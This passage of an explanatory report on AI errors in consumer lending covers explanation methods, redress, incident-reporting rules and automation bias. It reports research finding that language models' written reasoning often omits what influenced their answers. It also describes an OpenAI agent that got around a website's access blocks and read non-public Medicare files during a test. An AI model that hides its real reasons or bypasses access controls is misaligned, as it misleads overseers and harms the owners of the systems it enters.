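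However, the lender has to choose which counterfactual to give. The one about her address is true but useless as advice, and the one about income would have left the error hidden. A counterfactual also describes the model only as it was on the day of the decision. If the lender raises the pass mark next month, it may again refuse an applicant who has cut her borrowing to 0.4.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that no single cause is pivotal when a refusal has several independent reasons, so changing one would not reverse the decision. For example, an applicant might fail both the scorecard and the lender's minimum-income rule. The lender should give her both reasons, or she may spend a year paying off her cards and still be refused under the income rule.

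### Do the methods agree on complex models?

A person can calculate Shapley values for three inputs by hand. With *n* inputs, an exact calculation must consider 2^(*n* − 1) sets for each input, which means four sets for three inputs and more than 500 million for thirty. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the most common family of tools for calculating these values, therefore often estimates them from samples. It also usually compares the applicant with a sample of background records instead of one person. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

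For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools, and 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how they ranked, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. In 86% of responses to a further survey, people either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

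More recent work on credit data has found the same problem:

- *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP chose the same ten top inputs on German Credit, while LIME shared only six of them.
- Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The model had only 17 inputs, so two lists drawn at random would share about six. The agreement on order was too weak to rule out chance.
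- *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted people's ages into bands without altering the model. At most 5.8% of predictions changed, but for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the set-up, SHAP's attribution changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the lender's scorecard, LIME should recover roughly the same three weights for every applicant, while SHAP's contributions depend on how each applicant differs from the background records, so both could be right. A single method that gives different explanations for the same decision is harder to excuse.

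Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, changing the sample of 100 background records each time. With a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32%. On German Credit, the top input kept first place in 96% to 97% of runs. Inputs can swap places when their contributions are close. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, found that the consistency of a variable's SHAP values in a credit-card default model was related to the variable's importance.

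The lender could repeat the calculation and put in the letter only the reasons that keep appearing, but this takes time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, a single run on 9,000 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, the lender would need eight hours to explain a normal day's 3,000 refusals once and 40 hours to explain them five times, though it could buy more processors. Stable results can also be inaccurate. Summarising the background records into a few typical profiles made SHAP much more consistent from run to run, but in many cases the top inputs then differed from those SHAP found using all the records.

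### Can an overseer believe a language model's reasons?

If the lender replaced its scorecard with a language model that reads bank statements, the manager might not learn why the model refused someone, even if he read its reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This looks like a much better explanation than a list of contributions, but it may leave out what influenced the answer.

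Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). It gave models multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

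The lender could run a similar test by taking applications the model has approved, adding a note to each saying that a branch manager dislikes the applicant, and running them again. If the model then rejected some of these applicants but cited only their incomes, its stated reasons would be unfaithful. The lender would have to run each version many times because a language model's answers can vary even when the file is unchanged.

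The planted hints in Anthropic's study are artificial, and the models it tested are now old. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and constructs a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

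Other researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the model could still reach the correct answer (*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, 2024). If the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, those steps are poor evidence of how the model reached it.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the study tested only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. An overseer should therefore keep the internal reasoning, where the supplier provides it, as well as the final explanation. But even a model that appears faithful in tests can omit key factors from its reasoning.

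Written reasoning is still useful to an investigator. In the Hugging Face case, it helped METR's investigators find that some agents had recognised the attack was outside their task. An admission like that is quite strong evidence, but if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

### Asking the model afterwards

Pasting the refused application into a new chat the next day and asking the model why it got this wrong gives even weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote at the time. The model now has only the text someone gives it and no record of the calculations that led to the refusal. It may also be a different version. Because the question implies that there was a mistake, the model will probably supply a cause, and it may supply another if someone asks again. If the fault was in the data feed, nothing in the application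 shows that the utilisation figure was false.

These are mostly inferences from how language models work, but Pratama and Tseng ran a related test. They gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit score, including the direction of each one's effect, and told it to explain the result in plain language. In one case they audited, it described three factors as increasing the applicant's risk when the attributions showed them reducing it. The model had only 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a larger one might well have avoided these mistakes. But the task was easier than explaining an error from memory, because the model had been given the correct factors. Pratama and Tseng conclude that careful instructions aren't enough and that firms must check such text after the model writes it.

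The manager can use the model's answer as a suggestion to investigate. If it cites the applicant's irregular salary payments, his engineers can edit the application so that the payments are regular and run it again. The result would be evidence even if the model's suggestion was wrong.

### Should lenders use only interpretable models?

Because explanations can go wrong in so many ways, a lender might avoid models that need them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She thinks that trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated for people to follow, is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Another reason to avoid black boxes is that an explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong for some inputs. Otherwise,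 the lender could use the explanation as the model.

The main objection to her view concerns accuracy. If a complex model predicts repayment better, a lender that gives it up will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who can't afford it. If a simpler model wrongly refused an extra 1% of applicants at the lender with the faulty feed, that would be 100 people a day, twice as many as the feed harmed. Those people would be wrongly refused even though the lender could explain each decision very well.

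So a lot depends on how large the difference in accuracy is. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which combinations of many models consistently gained three to five percentage points of AUC. It also notes that logistic regression, a simple method similar to the lender's scorecard, remains the standard in regulated consumer lending.

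Newer interpretable models may have closed much of that accuracy gap. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The manager could see on a graph, for example, that credit utilisation might not lower the score at all up to 0.3 but might lower it a great deal above 0.8. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describe the machine's accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost, a leading black-box method. The second paper also recommends a form of logistic regression that takes some of its inputs from small decision trees.

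A better AUC may also make little difference to decisions. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models improved AUC by 1.4 percentage points over the best single model, but it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in their test data than a well-tuned random forest did. A lender should therefore count decisions as well as compare AUCs. This result doesn't show that a scorecard would have done as well, because a random forest is also a black box.

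When a lender works with incomes, debts and payment records, anyone who wants to use a black-box model should have to justify it. The lender can train a black-box model and a simpler one on its own data, count how many decisions differ, and judge whether any improvement is worth the weaker explanations. If the black-box model is much better, Rudin's rule would be hard to defend to the people the simpler model wrongly refused.

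The rule is harder to follow for tasks such as reading bank statements, where no scorecard can replace a language model. The lender could use the language model only to extract figures from the statements, then use a scorecard to make the decision. Reviewers could then check the figures against the documents, and the score would need no further explanation.

The lender's formula is interpretable, with three inputs on one line, but the lender still refused 50 people a day because its faulty feed supplied a false number. The formula's simplicity would have helped afterwards, because an engineer could recalculate the applicant's score in a minute and see that the correct utilisation figure reversed the refusal.

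### Why did the lender rely on it?

No analysis of the model can explain why people chose to use it. Those people have to explain it themselves, and they should write down their reasons at the time. In *Explainability and AI*, a comment article on AI in mortgage lending, Gatenby (2026), a consultant who advises on AI, argues that firms must be able to show that their conclusions were justified when they reached them, and that it is a mistake to leave the documentation until afterwards. He estimates that AI models are replaced about every six months, so a firm may be unable to recover an accurate account later, even if it can produce a plausible one. His point also applies to people's memories. A manager who has just learned that his feed harmed hundreds of applicants may sincerely remember having had better reasons for approving it than he did.

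Before launch, the lender's manager could record the following on a page or two:

- what the system is for, and which decisions it may not make;
- how often it was wrong in tests, and for which kinds of applicant;
- which simpler models the lender tried, and why it rejected them;
- what the lender knew about the quality of each data source;
- which risks he accepted, and what would make him reconsider.

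For the utilisation feed, the truthful entry might have been that the supplier had a good reputation and nobody had considered what would happen if its figures changed. That would have been embarrassing to write, and someone reading it before launch might have asked for a check on the incoming figures.

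## What has to be corrected, compensated and reported?

The lender knows that its supplier's update caused the wrong refusals, and it has stopped sending these refusals. It now has to reconsider the decisions people dispute, find everyone else the fault harmed, and repair the system and the controls that let the fault through. Suppose the lender had no alarm and the fault ran for ten days, making 500 of its 30,500 refusals in that period wrong.

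### Reconsidering one refusal

The applicant who scored 550 asks for a review. If the reviewer runs the system again, it will read the same utilisation of 0.9 and give the same score. To reconsider the refusal properly, someone has to look at her card statements, replace the 0.9 with 0.3, and have the authority to reverse the decision. With the right figure she scores 610, ten points above the pass mark.

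The lender still has to check that she can afford the loan, because her circumstances may have changed since she applied. If she can, and she still wants it, the lender should offer the terms she would have had at the time, even if its rates have since gone up.

The lender should also correct its records. If the 0.9 stays on her file, the next system that reads it may refuse her again. The supplier holds the same wrong figure and may be selling it to other lenders. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, but she can't use that right unless she knows about the error. The lender should therefore tell both her and the supplier that the figure is wrong.

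The reviewer should record why she reversed the refusal. If ten notes in a week read "supplier's utilisation figure wrong", the manager can see a pattern, which he couldn't if they only read "reversed on appeal".

### Looking for everyone else

A look-back is a search through past decisions for other people harmed by the same error. The lender first decides which decisions to check. Looking only at refused applicants whose utilisation jumped by more than 0.5 was an easy way to detect the fault, but a look-back limited to them could miss people. An overstatement of just 0.1 lowers a score by ten points, enough to refuse someone who should have scored 605. A computer can replay all 30,500 refusals, so the lender has little reason to check fewer. It should also check its other systems. If it uses the same feed to set credit card limits, it may have wrongly cut some existing customers' limits.

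Next, the lender replays each decision with the correct utilisation to see whether it should have approved the applicant at the time. It uses the model and lending rules in force on the day of the decision, because today's model would show only whether it would approve her now. Suppose the replay reverses 500 refusals involving 480 people, 20 of whom applied twice.

The supplier may be unable to recover the correct figure for some applicants. The lender can ask them for card statements, but many won't reply. For those who don't, it could treat anyone who would have passed on the previous month's figure as wrongly refused. This would compensate a few people who really had borrowed more, but it is fairer than making applicants lose out because records are missing.

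If a language model had made the decisions, someone might be approved in 27 of 30 replay runs. The lender would need a rule for these cases, such as treating anyone approved in at least half the runs as wrongly refused. It should choose the rule before seeing how much each option would cost.

The lender then writes to all 480 people, whether or not they complained. An unexpected letter offering money looks like a scam, so people need a way to check it through the lender's usual phone number or website. The lender shouldn't require a claim form, since it has already established that the refusals were wrong.

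### How much does the lender owe?

Compensation usually aims to put a person in the position she would have been in without the error. Suppose the applicant wanted £6,000 over three years. The lender would have charged her 9% a year, but after the refusal she borrowed the money elsewhere at 19%. For a loan of *P* repaid in *n* equal monthly payments, at a monthly interest rate of *r*, each payment is:

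*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Her repayments are £190.80 a month at 9% and £219.94 at 19%. The difference is £29.14 a month, or about £1,050 over the three years. The lender could pay her that amount, plus something for the trouble it caused. It could instead lend her enough at 9% to pay off the other loan, and reimburse her for any early repayment charge and the extra interest she has already paid.

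Other people's losses vary. Someone who borrowed interest-free from his sister may have lost only a few hours, while a self-employed driver who couldn't buy a van may have lost a month's income. The lender could quickly send everyone £100, at a cost of £48,000, and invite people with larger losses to provide details. It may be able to recover the money from the supplier, but it shouldn't make applicants wait while the two companies argue.

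### Hello Digit's overdrafts

The US savings app Hello Digit shows how redress can fail even when a firm has promised it. The app charged customers $5 a month to move money from their current accounts into savings, with an algorithm deciding when and how much. The company promised never to transfer more than customers could afford, and to reimburse them if it caused an overdraft. In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the app routinely caused overdrafts and that the company often refused to reimburse people. Goodman and Tilley, two lawyers who summarised the case, note that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

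Hello Digit had plenty of warning that its service was causing overdrafts. Customers complained about them every day, and the company had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017. Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* reports that the company estimated that 1% to 2% of its users had overdrafts because of the service. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the CFPB alleged that the company knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information.

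The company excluded many of the people it had harmed from reimbursement. Until at least mid-2020, it reimbursed no more than two overdrafts, according to Vixio. *Algorithmic Action*, by the US credit union trade group NAFCU, adds that the company refused claims from users who had disconnected their accounts or cancelled because of an overdraft. Customers could therefore lose the chance of reimbursement by protecting themselves from further overdrafts.

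The CFPB fined the company $2.7 million and ordered it to pay the claims it had refused. The CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* puts those claims at a minimum of $68,145, so the fine was about 40 times the minimum redress. At $35 each, a typical US overdraft fee at the time, that minimum would cover fewer than 2,000 of the nearly 70,000 requests. The company may have paid most of the others, or it may have owed well over the minimum.

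The redress went to people who had asked for reimbursement and been refused, so it left out customers who paid an overdraft fee and never asked. Hello Digit could probably have found many of them itself. Everyone who signed up had to give it access to their current account, so it could have searched for overdraft fees that followed its transfers.

### When must a UK lender look beyond complaints?

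The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, has complaint rules that require a firm to take reasonable steps to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems. For example, the firm might analyse individual complaints for a common root cause, consider whether that cause affects other products, and correct it where reasonable. If it finds such a problem, it should also consider what to do for customers who were harmed but haven't complained.

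If five applicants complain about their utilisation, the lender therefore has to correct their files and ask why the same figure keeps going wrong. It normally has eight weeks to give each complainant a final response. An applicant who is unhappy with the response, or hasn't received one by then, can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes without charging consumers. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the FCA counts the Ombudsman among the routes to redress when a firm's use of AI breaks FCA rules and harms consumers.

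The Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a firm finds that its acts or omissions have caused customers foreseeable harm, it must act in good faith to put things right, including by paying redress where appropriate. This applies whether the firm learned of the harm from a complaint or from its own monitoring.

The lender could have foreseen this kind of error, though it might argue that nobody could have predicted an update that left out one bank's unused cards. The same distinction applies to Matthias's responsibility gap.

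In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and bad uses of AI by firms. The examples create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out, but in them the FCA praises firms that monitor live outcomes so that they can deal with problems quickly. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, by contrast, describes firms that deployed AI before settling who governed it and had no clear route for escalating risks. The FCA also wants consumers to understand what they can do if something goes wrong, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The lender could include that information in every refusal letter.

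### Choosing a repair

Paying the 480 people doesn't protect future applicants, so the lender also has to change the system. It can do this in several ways, but the quickest ones don't always address the cause of the error.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Risk of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data | Hours or days, depending on the supplier | Every future decision that uses the feed, including those of other systems | Low if the supplier restores its old software, higher if it writes a new update |
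| Change a threshold or prompt | Minutes | Every future decision, including those with correct data | High, because it changes results for people the fault never affected |
| Restrict permissions | Minutes, if engineers have prepared for it | Only the actions it blocks | Low, but blocked cases pile up for people to handle |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes or hours, if the lender kept a copy | Whatever changed between versions | Moderate, because old faults return and the old version may not fit newer data |
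| Retrain the model | Days or weeks | The model's whole behaviour | High, especially if the training data contains the error |
| Replace the system | Months | Everything | Highest at first, because nobody has experience of the new system's faults |

The lender could lower its pass mark from 600 to 540 within minutes. This would approve anyone who was wrongly rejected because the supplier overstated their utilisation by up to 0.6, since an error of that size lowers a score by at most 60 points. But it would also approve everyone whose correct score is between 540 and 599, including people who can't afford the loan.

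Rolling back the model would not help here, because the investigators have already shown that the previous model refuses the same people. Retraining could make things worse. Some applicants whose utilisation was falsely recorded as 0.9 had enough income to pass anyway. If they repay, a model trained on their records may underestimate the risk of high utilisation.

The best immediate repair is to stop the system from refusing anyone whose utilisation has jumped, and send those cases to reviewers until the supplier restores its old software. The lender should then fix the controls that let the error through. It could check incoming figures against the previous day's and require the supplier to announce changes. It could do both for its income feed too, which could fail in a similar way.

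Restricting an AI agent's permissions might mean letting it draft a refusal letter but not send it. Rewriting the agent's prompt takes a minute and needs no engineer, but a new sentence can change how the agent handles cases unrelated to the fault, so the lender should test a changed prompt as carefully as a changed model.

### How can the lender show that the repair worked?

The lender can build a test set from the failure, using the 500 applicants it wrongly refused and the 1,000 applicants from the same ten days whose utilisation really had jumped and whom it was right to refuse. A successful repair approves the 500 and still refuses the 1,000. Without the second group, a system that approved everybody would pass.

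The set should also include unusual cases that the fault might affect. If an applicant's only cards are unused ones from the bank the supplier left out, the faulty software would divide a debt of zero by a limit of zero. The engineers should find out how the lender's system handles the result, since the system might treat it as a missing value and refuse the applicant.

Regression tests check whether a repair has broken something that used to work. The supplier can run its repaired software on data from an ordinary day before the update, and the lender can then replay that day's 10,000 decisions. None of the decisions should change, and if 40 do, somebody has to explain them before the restart.

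Tests of a language model need to be repeated, just as replays do. If a new prompt still leads to the mistake in 5% of runs, 59 test runs have about a 5% chance of missing it.

The lender can then restart the system on a small share of applications, such as 5%, or 500 a day, while reviewers check the results. If the repair had completely failed, the system would wrongly refuse about 2.5 of those applicants a day. The chance of a day with no wrong refusals would be 8% (0.995^500), and the chance of two such days in a row would be under 1%. If the repair had removed nine-tenths of the fault, the lender would need about 12 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every error, so the lender should give them the supplier's correct figures for comparison.

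The manager should write down when the case can close before he is under pressure to close it. An FCA reporting form makes a useful distinction here. In FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), an incident is resolved once the firm has dealt with its immediate impact, but closed only after the firm has reviewed it, remedied the outstanding vulnerabilities and identified the lessons. The lender might close its case when all of these are true:

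- the repaired system passes the failure tests and the regression tests;
- it has run at full volume for 20 working days without a wrong refusal from this cause;
- the lender has paid everyone it could reach, and tried at least three times to reach the rest;
- engineers have checked every other feed for the same weakness;
- someone who didn't design the repair has reviewed the evidence.

### Which errors must a firm report, and when?

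The lender may have to tell a regulator long before it can close the case. The table below lists four sets of rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology failures in finance. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
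|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and most other regulated financial firms | A major technology incident that affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data loss or meets two other thresholds, such as 10% of clients, a duration of 24 hours, or €100,000 in costs | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report a month after the update |
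| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| 36-hour rule (US) | Banks | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's operations or services, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after determining that such an incident has occurred |
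| Operational incident rules (UK) | All firms the FCA authorises, and some others | An incident that poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the safety of the firm or other firms, or to markets and confidence in the financial system | 24 hours after determining that it meets a threshold, or 4 hours after detection for payment firms |

The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, so they do not yet apply to lenders. Under Article 73, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, as banks do under DORA, needs to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A lender that built its own system counts as its provider, while one that bought the system must tell the provider about a serious incident.

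Under Article 73, a provider also may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The lender could still stop the system, but it should save an untouched copy before retraining or replacing the model.

In the United States, the 36-hour rule also requires companies that provide services to banks to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt those services for at least four hours. Our lender's supplier never went offline, so it could have supplied false figures for ten days without triggering that requirement.

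The UK rules take effect on 18 March 2027. The FCA declined to set numerical thresholds because firms differ so much in size and type (*Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting*, 2026). Instead, a firm must report an incident when it reasonably believes that the incident meets a threshold. About 90% of firms will file one short form with ten required questions. Linklaters explains that banks and other firms in the "enhanced" group must also update their reports and finalise them within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional circumstances.

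One incident may require several reports. Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) notes that the UK regime will operate alongside data protection law and alongside DORA for firms that DORA covers.

### Errors that fall outside all four rules

Most incident rules are about disruption, but an AI system can make harmful decisions while running normally. The table below applies the triggers to five possible failures, assuming for simplicity that the lender is a bank subject to all four sets of rules. The answers are judgements, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

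| Failure | DORA | AI Act, Article 73 | US 36-hour rule | UK incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lending system is down for two days | Probably | No | Probably | Possibly |
| The faulty feed causes 50 wrong refusals a day for ten days | Possibly, if costs reach €100,000 | Only if it breaches fundamental rights | Probably not | Only if the harm is intolerable |
| The model unlawfully discriminates against an ethnic group | Probably not | Yes | No | Possibly |
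| The model is too cautious and refuses many good applicants for months | No | No | No | Probably not |
| An agent tries to send 3,000 wrong refusals, but a limit blocks them | No | No | No | No |

If the bank whose cards the supplier left out served mostly one ethnic group, the refusals could amount to discrimination, and the feed error might then have to be reported under Article 73. All of the rules are harder to apply to an overcautious model, because there is no outage, no corrupted data and no obvious moment when an incident began. Yet such a model could cause more creditworthy people to be refused than the feed error did.

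The blocked refusals are a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The FCA's guidance says firms don't have to file incident reports on near misses. A firm must still consider its general duty to tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, and the guidance mentions near misses in connection with that duty. So the lender might have to contact its supervisor about the 3,000 refusals even without filing an incident form.

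In a speech on 19 October 2026, the FCA said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, The Paypers (2026) reports. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the speech as confirming that the existing rules on major incidents "will extend" to them. This seems to conflict with the rules the FCA published in March, which exclude near misses, and a speech can't amend those rules. Until the FCA amends them, the sensible course is to report a serious AI near miss to the firm's supervisor under the general duty.

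Near misses are worth reporting because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, but there can be too many to review. If the lender's software blocked an action its agent attempted in one of every thousand applications, there would be ten near misses a day, and a regulator receiving them from hundreds of firms would struggle to find the important ones. A firm could report only those that would have met an incident threshold if the block had failed.

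### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

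Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
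| 11 September | Agency staff see the e-mail in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI's e-mail arrived 84 days after the access, as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so the delay was mainly a failure to detect the access. But after documenting the incident, it waited at least 29 more days to send the e-mail. It attributed this wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

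The Australian agency could have begun its own investigation in August, and its portal stayed open to the same attack for about a month after OpenAI knew of the incident. A company has good reasons to check its facts before reporting, since a false alarm wastes other people's time, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the e-mail.

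None of the four sets of rules covered this case. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a mandatory system, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's report *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

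The case also shows why it matters when a deadline starts. According to the law firm TLT, the UK's 24 hours run from when a firm determines that an incident meets a threshold, not from when it first detects the incident. A firm that spent a month validating the facts could claim that the 24 hours had only just started, although the FCA expects it to report as soon as practicable. DORA leaves less room for this because its limit is usually 24 hours from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, though a firm that classifies an incident as major only later gets four hours from that classification.

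The lender could receive such a notice or send one. Its supplier needs an address at the lender that someone reads at night, and the lender needs to know in advance whom to contact at the regulator. On the first evening, the lender's manager could write that a supplier's false figures have caused an unknown number of wrong refusals since Monday night, that the lender has stopped sending refusals, and that he will provide an estimate by noon the next day.

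## How well do people carry out these tasks in practice?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice from an AI system in lending and hiring. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

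### Bankers with a biased adviser

The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the part of applicants. Each did sums for five minutes, then played a game in which a lender gave them 100 units of experimental money. The money grew to 300, and they could return any amount of it. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well at the sums and who would repay. The "generic" models could use an applicant's gender and nationality, while the "fair" models could not.

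Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some had no AI, some had a fair AI and some had a generic one. They all saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

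Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without any AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI, which favoured men, they were biased against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI didn't remove bias by nationality.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and contrast it with automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They therefore ignored a lot of useful advice, yet the AI's discrimination still influenced them.

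Choosing between two strangers in a game is different from reviewing a loan refusal, so the exact figures may not apply to the lender. Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals are also suggestive. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The lender's reviewers also never find out whether they were right to refuse an applicant.

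### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she follows incorrect advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a good applicant. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Experiments often measure only errors of commission.

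*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Those switches corrected 29 wrong answers but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones, and 38 of 560 gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, so the experts must have switched to a wrong answer in more than 7% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

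Radiologists did far worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

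| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Language models may make this worse because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions for half the trial's conditions. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

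Results may vary so much partly because some participants have little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But expertise doesn't always protect people, since Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias on a familiar task.

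### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while people creating content tended to gain. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse.

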